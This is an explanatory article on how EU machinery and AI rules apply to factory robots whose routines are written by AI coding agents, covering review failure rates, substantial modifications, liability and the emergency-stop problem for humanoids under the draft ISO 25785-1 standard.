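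*AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomes the end of double assessments and estimates that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change lifts the Act's strict requirements for AI that protects workers, and says such AI needs a robust safety standard.

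The critics are right that there will be a gap, but most of it does not come from moving machinery to the other list, because the Omnibus also delayed the Act's high-risk rules for other products until the same day in August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving systems apply from January 2027. They require manufacturers to prevent foreseeable human errors from creating hazards, to avoid monitoring tasks that need long concentration, and to have such machines communicate what they are about to do. None of these rules mentions automation bias, but a manufacturer that took them seriously would have to consider it.

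### A library that changes every week

A factory that adds one routine a year can follow the steps for version A without much trouble, but a coding agent might propose a new routine every week. If a reviewer wrongly passes one routine in a hundred, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. Careful review is therefore a poor way to keep the arm inside the fence. Safety functions that limit the arm's position and speed are more reliable, because they act on every routine, including any approved by mistake.

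The Regulation allows this approach because a change that the manufacturer foresaw and planned is not a substantial modification. The integrator could assess a range of permitted speeds, positions, loads and tools in advance, and the factory could then add routines within that range. The integrator would have to test the extremes of the range, including an arm at full stretch with the heaviest box. It would also have to define the task. If the documents describe the task as "moving boxes from the conveyor to the pallet", picking a box up from the floor may be outside it.

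Ten new routines may each be harmless and within the assessed range, but together bring workers into the cell more often, because each can get stuck in its own way. The legal definition applies to one modification at a time and gives no method for assessing their combined effect. It might be sensible for a factory to repeat the whole risk assessment after a set number of new routines, or whenever people start entering the cell more often.

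It is also uncertain who is responsible when a language model writes the change. The law refers to the natural or legal person who carries out a substantial modification, and a model is neither. If the factory's engineer requests, reviews and installs a routine, the factory is the obvious answer. If a supplier's AI agent writes routines in the cloud and sends them to robots automatically, the supplier has a much larger part in the modification. The companies should settle this in their contract, though a contract cannot remove either company's legal duties.

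### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

A factory might also send a humanoid into the aisle to fetch the box, which would avoid modifying the palletiser. But without power a humanoid would fall, perhaps onto the person who pressed the emergency stop, whereas an ordinary arm has brakes that hold it still.

Limiting the robot's speed would do little to soften the fall. If a stiff, evenly built robot of height L tips over from standing, the top of its head hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.7 metres, this is about seven metres a second, or 28 times the limit for testing an arm by hand. A real robot has knees and would fall differently, but the speed of its fall would still depend mainly on gravity and hardly at all on its walking speed.

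Under the Regulation, an emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements. The power does not have to be cut at once, so a humanoid could crouch or kneel before its motors switch off. It could also stand still with the power on, provided that it monitors and maintains the stop. The Regulation does not specify how quickly the robot must kneel, how much space it needs, or how reliable its balance control must be.

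ISO 25785-1, a standard still in development, is meant to settle such details for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that the project began in July 2025 and should take three years. By June 2026, ISO had sent out a committee draft for comment, an early stage at which the requirements can still change considerably.

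The proposal for the standard, published by the British standards body BSI, explains why existing standards are not enough. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial workplaces. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* similarly lists falls, attempts to regain balance and uneven ground as hazards that fit neither a fenced cell nor a driverless truck. In a presentation, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, an expert at the standards organisation ASTM, adds that people may expect more of a humanoid because of how it looks, and that untrained people may interact with it.

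Even when Part 1 of the standard is finished, it will not answer every question about a new routine, because it covers only the robot itself. Part 2, which ISO has yet to develop, is to cover the robot's use in a particular workplace, and fetching a box from an aisle falls mainly under that part. Part 1 also excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. Until both parts are available, a factory can assess a walking robot under the Regulation, but it will have to justify more of its decisions itself. The simplest precaution is to keep people farther away than the robot could reach if it fell, which is difficult in an aisle that people use.
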